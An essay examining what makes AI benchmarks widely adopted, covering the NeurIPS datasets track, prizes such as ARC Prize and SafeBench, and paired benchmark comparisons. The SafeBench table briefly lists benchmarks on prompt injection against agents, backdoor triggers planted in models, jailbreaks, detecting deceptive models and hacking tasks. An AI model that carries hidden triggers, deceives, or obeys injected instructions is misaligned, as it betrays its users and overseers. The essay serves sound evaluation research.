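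To measure the effect of a prominent result, a researcher would have to count the papers using the benchmark each month before and after the result, and do the same for a similar benchmark of the same age without such a result. Even then, a sudden improvement in models could cause both the result and the new interest, as may have happened with programming agents in early 2024.

Benchmark builders can make it easier for a team with a promising method to try their benchmark, even though they can't arrange a breakthrough. Cognition had to write its own harness to make SWE-bench work with agents. A team with less money or patience might have picked another benchmark.

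## Release venue, reputation and prizes

Researchers with a promising method can try a benchmark only if they have heard of it, and they will hesitate if they doubt that others will take the result seriously. People often say that prestige solves both problems. Prestige can come from the conference that published the benchmark, its creators' reputation, support from managers at large laboratories, or prize money. These work in different ways, and a benchmark can have one without the others.

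### The NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, used to publish very little work on benchmarks. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, counted fewer than five accepted papers a year that proposed new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. They attributed this partly to reviewing rules written for papers about algorithms. For example, NeurIPS hid authors' names from reviewers, but builders often cannot host a dataset anonymously. Reviewers of dataset papers also need to make checks that other papers don't require, such as checking how the builders collected the data and whether it will remain available.

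Vanschoren and Yeung also described a problem for dataset users, who find it harder to publish results on a lesser-known dataset than a record score on an established one. The new track gave builders somewhere to publish but did little about this problem, because papers on new algorithms still go to the main track.

The table shows how the track has grown. The 2021 figures come from Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (2021), the 2022 figures from NeurIPS (2022), and the 2023 figures from NeurIPS (2023). The rest come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), except the number accepted in 2024, which is calculated from the acceptance rate.

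| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Main track's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | – |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | – |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | about 460 | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | – | – | – |

By 2024 the track had become harder to get into and was as selective as the main conference. Acceptance was also less distinctive, because the track accepted more than two and a half times as many papers as in its first year.

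A benchmark accepted to the track gets a talk or a poster at the conference. Papers from the track have appeared in the main proceedings since 2022, after a separate volume in 2021. NeurIPS (2023) also told authors that the track makes work more visible to people looking for datasets. Track papers can win the conference's top awards too, and one of its four best papers of 2025 came from the track, according to NeurIPS (2025).

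The submission rules may help a benchmark's uptake as much as the publicity does, because a builder who meets them has already done much of the work needed to make the benchmark usable. In 2025 the NeurIPS track began to require lasting public hosting for the data and a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format. NeurIPS later reported that over 80% of the accepted papers used one of four popular hosting sites. The 2026 rules require executable code for any benchmark suite at submission, and the organisers can reject a paper without review if the code is missing.

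Acceptance is weaker evidence that the answer key is correct. In a NeurIPS survey after the 2025 decisions, 11% of respondents said they had judged papers without looking at the data. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and those who did were probably more conscientious than average, so the true share may be higher.

Reviewers also do not select for popularity. The track's chairs consider a dataset's merit highly subjective, and think a dataset that fills a gap in a small field may be worth as much as one on a well-known problem. This policy is sensible for a scientific conference, but it means that many accepted benchmarks will have few potential users.

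The number of accepted papers also makes wide use of any one dataset unlikely. In 2025, 84% of accepted papers introduced new datasets for benchmarks or other evaluations. If the track again accepted about a quarter of submissions, that would be roughly 420 papers with new datasets in one year. Baack and colleagues found only about 85 benchmarks that more than one developer highlighted in 2025, and most of those were not new. Many of the 420 papers would have covered subjects that no language model announcement mentions, such as robotics, but only a minority of the rest could have been highlighted.

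The studies of uptake described earlier were too small, or lacked the data, to show whether the venue itself makes a difference. The track's records would allow a better test. Its chairs found that reviewers' scores lie close together, so papers with the same average can differ greatly in merit, and they also asked senior reviewers to rank the papers. Decisions near the cut-off must depend partly on luck. A researcher could follow the benchmarks just above and just below the cut-off for a few years and count the papers that report results on each. Some rejected papers would appear at other conferences, so the comparison would measure the advantage of NeurIPS over the next-best venue.

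In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track the Evaluations & Datasets track. NeurIPS (2026) explains that evaluation is now a subject of study in its own right, so the track welcomes audits, failed replications and analyses of saturation. New benchmarks are still eligible, but their authors should explain what claims the scores can support and under which assumptions. Benchmark builders can therefore expect more competition for places and more scrutiny after publication, because finding faults in a popular benchmark is now a recognised way to get a paper into the conference.

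### The authors' reputation

Until 2026, reviewers in the track could often see who had built a dataset. The new rules hide the names unless the data cannot be anonymised. If well-known groups' share of acceptances now falls relative to their share of submissions, this would suggest that their names had influenced reviewers. It would be weak evidence about whether names influence users, who see them on the published paper.

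When a benchmark has a well-known author, users may be more likely to open the paper, to assume that the answer key is sound, and to know somebody on the team who can help with a broken installation. Safety benchmarks by well-known authors do tend to be cited more widely, but as with the 2018 datasets, nobody has separated the effect of the name from that of better questions.

Cybench illustrates the difficulty. It tests whether language models can carry out cyberattacks, using 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* lists the US and UK government AI safety institutes and Anthropic among Cybench's users. Andy Zhang, the student in the title, designed the concept, built the first version of the code and wrote most of the paper. But he was guided by three Stanford professors, including Percy Liang,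 who was already known for HELM.

Liang's name may have reassured those first users. They also clearly needed such a test, since all three were trying to judge whether new models were dangerous, and the code and data were free. Any of these could explain the early uptake. For a student without a reputation, it is encouraging that someone in Zhang's position could do most of the work and still have senior co-authors. The arrangement has few drawbacks and would be worth copying even if the co-authors' contacts mattered more than their names.

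### Support from managers

Backing can also come from inside the companies that train large models. Wei argues that a key part of a team leader's job is to dictate which benchmark the team should optimise. He therefore advises benchmark builders to win over managers, who will ask their teams to run the benchmark.

When a manager asks for a score on an unfamiliar benchmark, much of the risk that keeps researchers away from it disappears, because they don't have to defend the week it takes to get one. One person can install the benchmark for the whole team. Once several versions of a model have scores, the next version needs one for comparison, so the benchmark may stay in use even after the manager has moved on to something else.

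Wei's example is MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark he made at Google with Dipanjan Das, who worked on another team. Wei says he chose Das because he was fun to work with, not to promote the benchmark, but he thinks Das liked it, and it became fairly popular on Das's team. This is modest evidence. It doesn't explain why Anthropic also used MGSM, and Wei may have taken the benchmark to OpenAI himself when he later moved there.

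SWE-bench Verified is a stronger example because OpenAI created it partly for its own risk assessments. An outside builder cannot make a company care about a benchmark, but can find out which decisions its managers face. A manager deciding whether a model is safe to release, or which of two training datasets is better, has much more reason to use a benchmark that helps with the decision than one whose builder simply asks companies to report their scores.

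Support within one company may not spread beyond it. Most benchmarks in the 2025 announcements appeared in only one developer's releases. Rivalry is not always a serious obstacle, since Google made OpenAI's GSM8K famous, though companies may be more reluctant to use a benchmark on which a rival's model leads. If a builder has to choose, an ally at a second company would probably help more than another at the first.

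### ARC-AGI before the large prize

Prize money can attract people to a benchmark without their managers' involvement. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that testing skills it has already practised cannot measure this. Each puzzle in the original set therefore has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after the rule is applied, then works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

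Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, held the first large ARC competition in 2020, with $20,000 in prizes. About 900 teams entered, and the winner solved roughly 20% of the hidden puzzles. Lab42, a Swiss laboratory, organised further contests in 2022 and 2023. The best score was still only 33% when Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024.

The new contest had an advertised prize pool of $1 million. It drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams, according to ARC Prize (2024). The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, a gain of 22.5 points in about six months. The previous 13-point gain had taken four years.

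The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, a new set of more complex puzzles. It drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries (ARC Prize, 2025), and the best system solved 24% of the hidden puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. That score cannot be compared with the 55.5% because the puzzles were different. It was far below the 85% objective (ARC Prize, 2025), and the grand prize went unclaimed for a second year.

### What the money did

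The rewards were small for most entrants. Divided equally, $1 million would have given each of the 1,430 teams about $700, and nobody won the grand prize. In 2025 the five highest-scoring teams shared $50,000, according to ARC Prize's list of winners, which is equivalent to $34 for each team that entered. A strong team could reasonably hope for more, but the typical entrant must have had other reasons to take part.

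The headline prize was fifty times as large in 2024 as in 2020, but the number of teams was only about 60% higher. Even that increase may have had other causes, since language models had improved enormously and Kaggle had grown. The larger prize could still have attracted stronger teams or led teams to work harder, which a count of teams does not show.

Publicity probably explains why companies responded better than the money does. The organisers, ARC Prize, said they knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles, and had heard from several large companies with internal projects. If this is right, these companies were unlikely to be competing for a share of $1 million, since a good result on a test that language models were famous for failing would have been worth more to them. The size of the prize still mattered to people who did not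 need the money, because it helped make the test famous.

OpenAI's involvement fits this explanation. In December 2024, two weeks after the organisers named that year's winners, ARC Prize reported a breakthrough score for OpenAI's o3 model. The score was on a secondary leaderboard for systems that exceed the contest's computing limits, so it could not win the grand prize. OpenAI has continued to publicise its results on ARC-AGI-3.

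The effect of better models is harder to isolate. Scores on the secondary leaderboard rose almost in step with those in the 2024 contest, which surprised the organisers because leaderboard entrants could use leading commercial models and about a thousand times as much computing. This suggests that larger models alone did not cause the progress in the contest. But the two groups could read about each other's methods, and the contest's entrants also benefited from better small models, so the parallel scores do not show how much progress there would have been without a prize.

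The contest had a clearer effect on what people published. It offered separate awards for papers, and the best paper in 2025 earned $50,000, twice as much as the best score. Researchers submitted 90 papers that year, up from 47 in 2024, while the number of teams hardly changed. Some of the papers would presumably have appeared anyway, and researchers may have added a section on ARC-AGI to work already under way. Such papers are still useful to a benchmark's builder because they give later researchers methods to compare against.

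The winners also had to make their work public, so others could improve on the methods from each contest. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, identify that year's main idea as the refinement loop, in which a system writes a program for one puzzle and repeatedly revises it. The computing limit kept the contest open to small groups. The winning paper had a single author and used "tiny networks", a phrase from its title. A prize for the highest score at any cost would have favoured companies with large budgets and might have produced nothing that others could use.

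Besides awarding prize money, the organisers published analyses of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini during the first half of 2025, and then tested all the major reasoning systems. Wei recommends this kind of free testing. It may account for a good part of ARC-AGI's continuing prominence, and it is affordable for builders who cannot offer a famous prize. At the illustrative costs used earlier, $50,000 would pay for testing about 33 models on a 500-task agent benchmark.

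### SafeBench

Wei observes that work on evaluations is usually not rewarded as well as work on models. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition addressed this by paying people to build benchmarks, whereas the ARC Prize pays people to solve one. (For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center and its partner used a prize pool to reward the writers of individual questions.)

The SafeBench competition opened on 25 March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The Center for AI Safety's rules excluded benchmarks released before that date. Entrants had to distinguish clearly between safety and general ability, so that progress on a benchmark would not merely mean more capable models. They also had to make the code and data public, unless a dangerous subject made this unwise.

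Nearly a hundred submissions arrived by the deadline in February 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy the measurements were to evaluate. They announced eight winners in April.

| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking tasks from professional competitions | 40 tasks |
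| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents resist malicious instructions in the data they read | 97 tasks, over 600 security tests |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model | – |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | 40 flaws |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks written for text models also work on models that accept images | 20,000 text prompts, 8,000 images |
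| Poser | $20,000 | Detecting deceptive models from their internal workings | 324 pairs of models |
| SAD | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation | Over 13,000 questions |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding errors in biological laboratory protocols | – |

The expected prize was about $2,500 per submission, which would not pay for many weeks of work on a benchmark. But anyone who had already written a paper could submit it unchanged, so entering took almost no extra work. A prize on these terms is more likely to influence a researcher choosing between two projects than to fund a new project.

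The Center praised the three first-prize winners, including Cybench, partly for their large datasets, but Cybench has only 40 tasks. A score near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 8 points, which early users evidently accepted. Cybench also divides each task into smaller steps, so users can see how far a model got before it failed.

Cybench and AgentDojo had both attracted attention before they won. The Center's announcement listed the two government institutes and Anthropic as users of Cybench, which had been public for at most thirteen months. AgentDojo had appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) says it had since attracted a lot of interest, though the company helped develop AgentDojo and names no users. The announcement mentions no outside users for the other seven winners.

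The award therefore cannot have caused the uptake that Cybench is best known for. Judges who look for useful, easily scored benchmarks will tend to pick ones that would have found users anyway, and they may take existing users as a sign of quality. Growth in the use of Cybench or AgentDojo since April 2025 would not by itself show that the award helped, because a benchmark with three prominent users in its first year is likely to gain more in its second.

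The losing submissions would provide a better comparison, if the Center has kept the judges' ratings. Someone could count the papers that reported results on each of the eight winners and the eight closest runners-up, before and after the announcement. With groups this small, only a large effect would show up, but finding one would still add to what is now known about prizes of this kind.

SafeBench was meant to encourage people to create safety benchmarks, so it may have succeeded even if the award brought the winners no new users. A funder who mainly wants benchmarks to be used could, for example, pay half the prize at the announcement and the rest a year later, provided that at least three groups unconnected with the builders had published results by then. The builders would then have a reason to fix installation problems, answer questions and test other people's models during the months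 when a new benchmark most needs users.

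## Similar benchmarks with different uptake

Popular benchmarks differ from neglected ones in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much a prize, a famous author or a clear metric contributed to their popularity. Comparing similar benchmarks in pairs makes this a little easier. In a fair pair, both benchmarks appeared at about the same time and were aimed at the same researchers. The less-used one must also have no fault that would explain its neglect by itself, such as data that nobody could download.

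Citation totals would be misleading here because the HumanEval paper also introduced OpenAI's Codex model, and many researchers presumably cite it for that. Later papers that report scores on a benchmark, or use those scores to choose models, are better evidence. They usually show which benchmark people used more, but not by how much.

Four pairs cannot prove much. If the two benchmarks in each pair differ on a feature that has no effect on uptake, the more popular one will still have the supposedly better version in all four pairs one time in 16. With eight independent features of this kind, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is about 40%. The pairs are also not a random sample, and two of them only partly satisfy the rule.

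### GLUE and decaNLP

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tests of English understanding into one benchmark. Two months later, *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) combined ten language tasks into another, decaNLP. Both teams wanted to encourage general language systems instead of systems specialized in one task, and both used datasets that researchers already knew. Of the four pairs, GLUE and decaNLP fit the rule best.

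In GLUE, a system only has to choose a label or give a rating, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. decaNLP has ten tasks, which include some like these but also translation into German, summarizing news articles and writing database queries. decaNLP phrases every task as a question about a passage, so that one model can do all ten without task-specific parts.

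| | GLUE | decaNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2018 | June 2018 |
| Training examples | about 950,000 | about 1.9 million |
| Test examples | about 425,000 | about 76,000 |
| Headline metric | Average over nine tasks, out of 100 | Sum over ten tasks, out of 1,000 |
| Best launch score | 70.0 | 571.7 (on validation data) |
| Starting code | Yes | Yes |
| Builders | New York University, University of Washington, DeepMind | Salesforce Research |

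Neither headline score is ideal. GLUE's average gives every task equal weight, so one question in the smallest task (146 questions) counts as much as about 2,700 in the largest. decaNLP's sum includes a BLEU score for translation, and even excellent translators don't get close to 100 on BLEU because their wording differs from the reference. The highest achievable decaNLP score is therefore unknown, but well below the nominal maximum of 1,000.

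decaNLP was also more work. A GLUE user could run any kind of system on the test questions, even a separate model for each task, and upload the answers to a website. decaNLP wanted one model for everything, trained on about twice as many examples, some of them long articles.

This restriction lowered the scores in decaNLP's launch paper. When McCann and colleagues trained their best network separately on each of the ten tasks, its scores totaled 586.1, though such a total does not count under the benchmark's rules. The best total for a single network trained on all ten tasks together was 571.7. Among GLUE's baselines, joint training did better, with 70.0 for the best jointly trained model and 66.5 for the best set of separate ones. Readers of the GLUE paper could see that joint training, which the benchmark was meant to encourage, already improved scores.

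Wang and colleagues, who built GLUE, called decaNLP more ambitious than their own benchmark but less immediately practical. They had a stake in the comparison, but the launch results support their view. They also wrote that decaNLP had no leaderboard, although McCann and colleagues mention one. Perhaps it was not yet running when Wang and colleagues checked.

GLUE's success is closely tied to BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018. OpenAI's first GPT model had scored 72.8 on GLUE in June, and BERT raised the record to 80.5. BERT reads a text and produces a label, a rating or a passage copied from it. It could therefore handle GLUE's tasks with only small additions, but would have needed another component to write decaNLP's translations and summaries. BERT's creators left out one GLUE task, WNLI, on which no system in GLUE's launch paper had done better than always giving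 the most common answer. This omission is probably why some papers count eight tasks.

According to its launch paper, solving GLUE was beyond the models and methods of the time. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that models saturated it within a year. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019, and by April 2021 models had overtaken people on its leaderboard too. Rapid gains probably helped GLUE at first, since researchers could announce a record with each new model.

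The best explanation for the gap is that GLUE fitted the methods researchers already had. The rival explanation is that GLUE was lucky in its early users. It came out two months before decaNLP, and GPT and BERT soon gave it two prominent results, after which other researchers could have chosen it because it was already popular. The two explanations are hard to separate, since GLUE was so easy for BERT's creators to use only because it fitted their model.

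decaNLP was the better guide to where the field was going. People now routinely give one general model an instruction in ordinary words, much as decaNLP did. Its network could even attempt tasks it had not trained on. Without any training on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with three possible labels, it got 62% right. Some researchers did take decaNLP up. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) used it to study whether learning several tasks together harms performance, which is the question it was built for.

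### HumanEval and APPS

APPS and HumanEval both test whether a model can write working Python programs from a description. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) presented 10,000 problems collected from programming websites, with half set aside for testing. Two months later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written problems.

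| | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2021 | May 2021 |
| Test problems | 164 | 5,000 |
| Average tests per problem | 7.7 | 21.2 |
| Typical task | Complete one function | Write a whole program |
| Headline metric | Share of problems solved in one attempt | Share of problems whose program passes every test |
| Best launch score | 28.8% (37.7% after further training) | 1.12% |
| Starting code | Yes | Yes |
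| Builders | OpenAI | University researchers without a grant |

The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists APPS results for nine methods, so APPS was not neglected. Comparing the two benchmarks is still useful because researchers seem to have used them in different ways.

HumanEval became a common way to compare and choose models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) ran it on models from several developers within about seven months of its release. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) used HumanEval scores to choose the models for its experiment. That paper gives the number of problems as 146 instead of 164, so the researchers may have relied on the scores without looking closely at the test. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) uses HumanEval results to plot the progress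 of leading models.

Codex's results show why a developer would prefer HumanEval to APPS. Codex far outscored GPT-Neo, an earlier open model, on HumanEval but not on APPS. It solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, compared with 6.4% for GPT-Neo. On APPS, it solved 4.14% of the introductory problems, 0.14% of the interview problems and 0.02% of the competition problems. Weighted by the number of problems at each level, that comes to 0.9%, slightly below GPT-Neo's 1.12%. GPT-Neo had the advantage of training on APPS problems, and a different setting would have raised Codex's score somewhat.

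HumanEval also distinguished between much weaker models. Chen and colleagues tested eight sizes of Codex, and the score rose with each increase in size, from 2.0% for the smallest to 28.8% for the largest. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, so readers could see a clear change from one generation of models to the next.

To get more information from 164 problems, Chen and colleagues also let a model try each one several times. Their metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

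pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With ten programs, two of them correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems. Given 100 attempts, Codex solved over 70% of HumanEval, which told researchers that a good way of choosing among a model's answers could be worth a great deal.

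HumanEval's small test set made such experiments practical. Attempting every problem once takes 164 programs on HumanEval and 5,000 on APPS. Checking them takes up to about 1,300 tests on HumanEval and 106,000 on APPS. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem to estimate pass@k, which is 32,800 programs on HumanEval and would be a million on APPS.

Some later users tested on only part of APPS. *Magicoder* (2023), which introduced a family of coding models, used 300 of its problems, following an earlier paper. Only 60 of these were at competition level, so a score of 1.7% there means one solved problem. The nine methods in the 2025 survey are also hard to compare, because some have separate scores for the three levels, others have a total, and only one has both. A fixed short version with one official total score would have prevented much of this.

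APPS also had a fault in its tests, though not a disabling one. Some problems have only two or three tests, which a wrong program can pass by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 18 such problems that GPT-Neo had passed and found that nine of the solutions were wrong. They put the error rate below 1% by dividing those nine by the total number of problems with so few tests. But GPT-Neo scored only 1.12%, or about 56 solved problems, so nine false passes would be about a sixth of its apparent successes.

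Developers preferred HumanEval, most plausibly because its launch scores separated the models of the time and its test set was small. A serious alternative explanation is that OpenAI created it, which gave anyone comparing a new model with Codex an obvious reason to use it. The same 164 problems from a university group could have attracted far less notice.

APPS measured progress more precisely and over a wider range. Near 50% accuracy, its standard error is 0.7 points, compared with about 4 for HumanEval. Its problems ranged from counting vowels to international competition questions, so models could still improve their scores long after they could complete simple functions. HumanEval had cleaner data at launch. Chen and colleagues wrote new problems for it because GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, already held more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from Codeforces,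 one of APPS's sources.

### Fixed test sets and Dynabench

Facebook AI and several universities built Dynabench because models were quickly saturating benchmarks such as GLUE. On this web platform, people write examples they hope a current model will get wrong, and others check the answers. The examples are then used to test and train models. Once a better model is available, the next round begins with that model as the target.

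The natural comparison for Dynabench is with fixed test sets for the same tasks, such as SNLI and MultiNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another. These sets were older and already had users, so the comparison only partly satisfies the rule. The evidence on uptake is also indirect. All of Wei's main examples of successful benchmarks are fixed test sets, which suggests that Dynabench did not displace them but does not show how many people used Dynabench.

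Dynabench started with four tasks: inference between sentences, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. By April 2021 it had about 268,000 examples. Its main metric was the validated error rate, the share of human-written examples that fooled the model and passed validation. This rate ranged from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech, so models had plenty of room to improve.

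How often annotators fool a model depends on the annotators as well as the model. Suppose annotators fool a model with 40% of their examples in one round and its successor with 30% in the next. The new model may be better, or the second group of annotators may have been less inventive. To find out, researchers have to run both models on the same examples, which means using a fixed test set again.

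Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that the difficulty of comparing results over time was probably the main hurdle to adoption. They pointed out that translation researchers already worked with a new test set every year and did not compare BLEU scores across years. They also recommended testing new models on all earlier rounds, but old models must then be tested on each new round too, or their scores will be incomplete.

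A second system, *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), was meant to take over that work. It let researchers submit their models to Dynabench, which ran them in the cloud and also measured speed, memory use and robustness. Dynabench could then test old models on new data automatically, but this has the same drawback as a hidden test set, since users have to hand over their models. *Dynatask* (2022) made it easier for other researchers to set up their own tasks on the platform.

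The data also cost more. Kiela and colleagues put the price of a checked example at about $1.00 in ANLI, an inference dataset that people built by trying to fool models, compared with $0.50 in SNLI and $0.64 in MultiNLI. At these prices, ANLI would have to stay useful twice as long as SNLI to be worth the extra money. The price also tends to rise as models improve. At a hypothetical $0.25 per attempt, a usable example costs $0.75 when one attempt in three fools the model and $2.50 when one in ten does. In the later rounds of ANLI, crowd workers fooled the model less than one time in ten.

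A benchmark can be widely used even if its questions change. LiveCodeBench regularly adds new programming problems, and AIME has new questions every year, yet both were among the few benchmarks widely used in the 2025 model announcements. Their builders get new questions from existing competitions, and anyone can identify the exact version used for a score. A benchmark can also succeed with live human judgment, which LMSYS gets from visitors who compare chatbots. Dynabench combined changing questions with paid annotators, a target that depended on the current model, and a platform that users had to learn.

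Unstable comparisons therefore seem the best explanation for the gap in uptake, partly because Dynabench's builders expected the problem. The fixed sets' head start remains a strong rival explanation. Interest was also moving from short classification tasks to general-purpose language models, which would have reduced uptake of Dynabench's first four tasks whatever its design.

Dynabench was better at exposing weaknesses. Models that scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds of ANLI, where random guessing gets about 33%. Annotators fooled the sentiment analysis model with 35% of their examples, even though many people considered the task solved. ANLI also suggests a compromise between changing and fixed benchmarks. Its builders collected it in three rounds against successively stronger models, but each finished round was a fixed test set, and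 OpenAI reported GPT-3's scores on ANLI in 2020.

### RobustBench and the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge

An image classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail when someone deliberately alters a picture to fool it. By 2020, researchers had published more than 3,000 papers on this problem, but it was often unclear which of the proposed defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a standard test and a public leaderboard. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already set out a broader challenge from Google. Both projects were aimed at the same researchers, but the two-year gap between them makes the comparison less fair.

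In Google's challenge, a system had to tell birds from bicycles in any picture that people find unambiguous. Ordinary models could already do this perfectly on ordinary photographs. The task was hard because an opponent could use any picture, as long as people still agreed on the answer. Several people labelled each image in the dataset, and the organisers kept only the images with unanimous labels.

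RobustBench's main leaderboards set a fixed numerical limit on changes to a picture, low enough that the correct label should stay the same, so no one has to check the altered pictures. A program runs four standard attacks in turn and saves computation by skipping pictures on which an earlier attack succeeded. The metric is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after all four attacks.

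This automatic scoring is probably the main reason for the difference in uptake. With RobustBench, a researcher can test a model using a single command and compare the score with everyone else's. In the Google challenge, an altered picture counts only if people still agree on what it shows. A year after the challenge launched, *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) called the area relatively under-explored and noted that it was hard to compare the strength of different attacks fairly.

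The challenge did have some users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) proposed a method for training robust classifiers and applied it to the bird-or-bicycle data, a set of 30,000 images. RobustBench was used much more. An updated version of its launch paper lists more than 120 evaluations, and in July 2026 *VanillaBench* described it as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field.

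RobustBench also gave newcomers over 80 robust models that anyone could download, and its builders evaluated submitted models themselves. Models were improving but still had far to go. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best model in the updated paper had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, compared with 92.23% on unaltered pictures. The runner-up, from five months earlier, had reached 65.87%.

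The earlier project RobustML may be a fairer comparison than Google's challenge. It also collected claims about defences against altered images, but it relied on other researchers to submit the evaluations. Croce and colleagues say researchers did not submit them often enough to keep it up to date. They were promoting a rival, but their account is plausible because checking someone else's defence takes time and brings little credit. RobustBench's builders did the first round of checking themselves and invited others to improve on it.

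Timing is the only other explanation that remains plausible. By 2020, researchers had published many defences that could be ranked, and small changes within a numerical limit were already the most studied version of the problem. Google's challenge was an attempt to move researchers to a new version, which had few earlier results for comparison. It might have attracted little work even with automatic scoring.

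The challenge was closer to the real problem, since an attacker outside the laboratory has no reason to keep changes small. Croce and colleagues accept that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient. They also exclude some types of defence because no standard test for them is reliable, which makes the leaderboard more trustworthy but less complete.

The sponsor's prestige explains little here. Researchers at three universities created RobustBench, which overtook a project from Google. Salesforce backed decaNLP and Facebook backed Dynabench, but neither benchmark became a standard. GLUE, which did, also had corporate funding. In this small group, only HumanEval had a clear advantage from its sponsor, and OpenAI contributed a breakthrough model as well as its name.

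## Benchmarks by Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety compared

The builders in those four pairs differed in money, contacts and reputation, so the benchmarks differed in more than design. Comparing benchmarks from a single group removes some of this variation. Dan Hendrycks co-authored all eight benchmarks discussed here, so comparing them also partly tests the advice he and Woodside give.

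Hendrycks's reputation still varies across these benchmarks, because he became much better known over the period. He was at UC Berkeley when he and his colleagues published MMLU in 2020 and MATH in 2021, and the Center for AI Safety was founded in 2022. The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks* later introduced him as the Center's director and an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI. Yet the earlier benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, are the two that nearly everyone used, which suggests that fame was not the main cause of uptake. Some of his fame also came from the benchmarks. Wei recalls that people found the name MATH too generic and started calling it "Hendrycks-math".

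The last column of the table is a rough judgement from research papers and developers' announcements, not a count of users.

| Benchmark | Task | Metric | Work for one full result | Venue | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (2020) | Judging everyday moral scenarios | Accuracy on five tasks | Training on each task, then about 20,000 test examples | ICLR | Specialist; some questions live on in MMLU |
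| MMLU (2020) | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Accuracy | 14,079 one-letter answers | ICLR | Saturated, but a common check on general ability |
| MATH (2021) | Competition mathematics | Exact match | 5,000 solutions, or 500 in a common subset | NeurIPS | Saturated, still cited |
| Jiminy Cricket (2021) | Behaving morally in text adventures | Harm and progress | 125 training experiments | NeurIPS | A few papers on text-game agents |
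| MACHIAVELLI (2023) | Pursuing goals ethically in story games | Reward and harm | Playing many long games | ICML | Specialist |
| WMDP (2024) | Knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | Accuracy, where lower is safer | A multiple-choice test, plus MMLU | ICML | In use in research on removing knowledge |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Expert academic questions | Accuracy | 2,500 answers, checked by a model | Preprint at release | Prominent in model releases |
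| Remote Labor Index (2025) | Freelance projects | Share a client would accept | Over 130 hours of human grading | Preprint at release | Cited in work on AI and jobs |

All eight benchmarks left plenty of room for improvement at launch and came with some public code. These shared features cannot explain why some did better than others, although they may still matter when comparing the group's work with everyone else's.

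### MMLU and ETHICS

MMLU and ETHICS have unusually similar origins. ETHICS came out in August 2020 and MMLU a month later, five researchers worked on both, and both papers appeared at the same conference. So the authors' names and the venue can't explain why only MMLU became a standard benchmark.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. In one task, a model decides whether a teacher's role includes giving students feedback or letting them cheat. In another, it scores two situations and is right if the more pleasant one gets the higher score. Other people checked the answers, and the researchers discarded scenarios on which the checkers disagreed.

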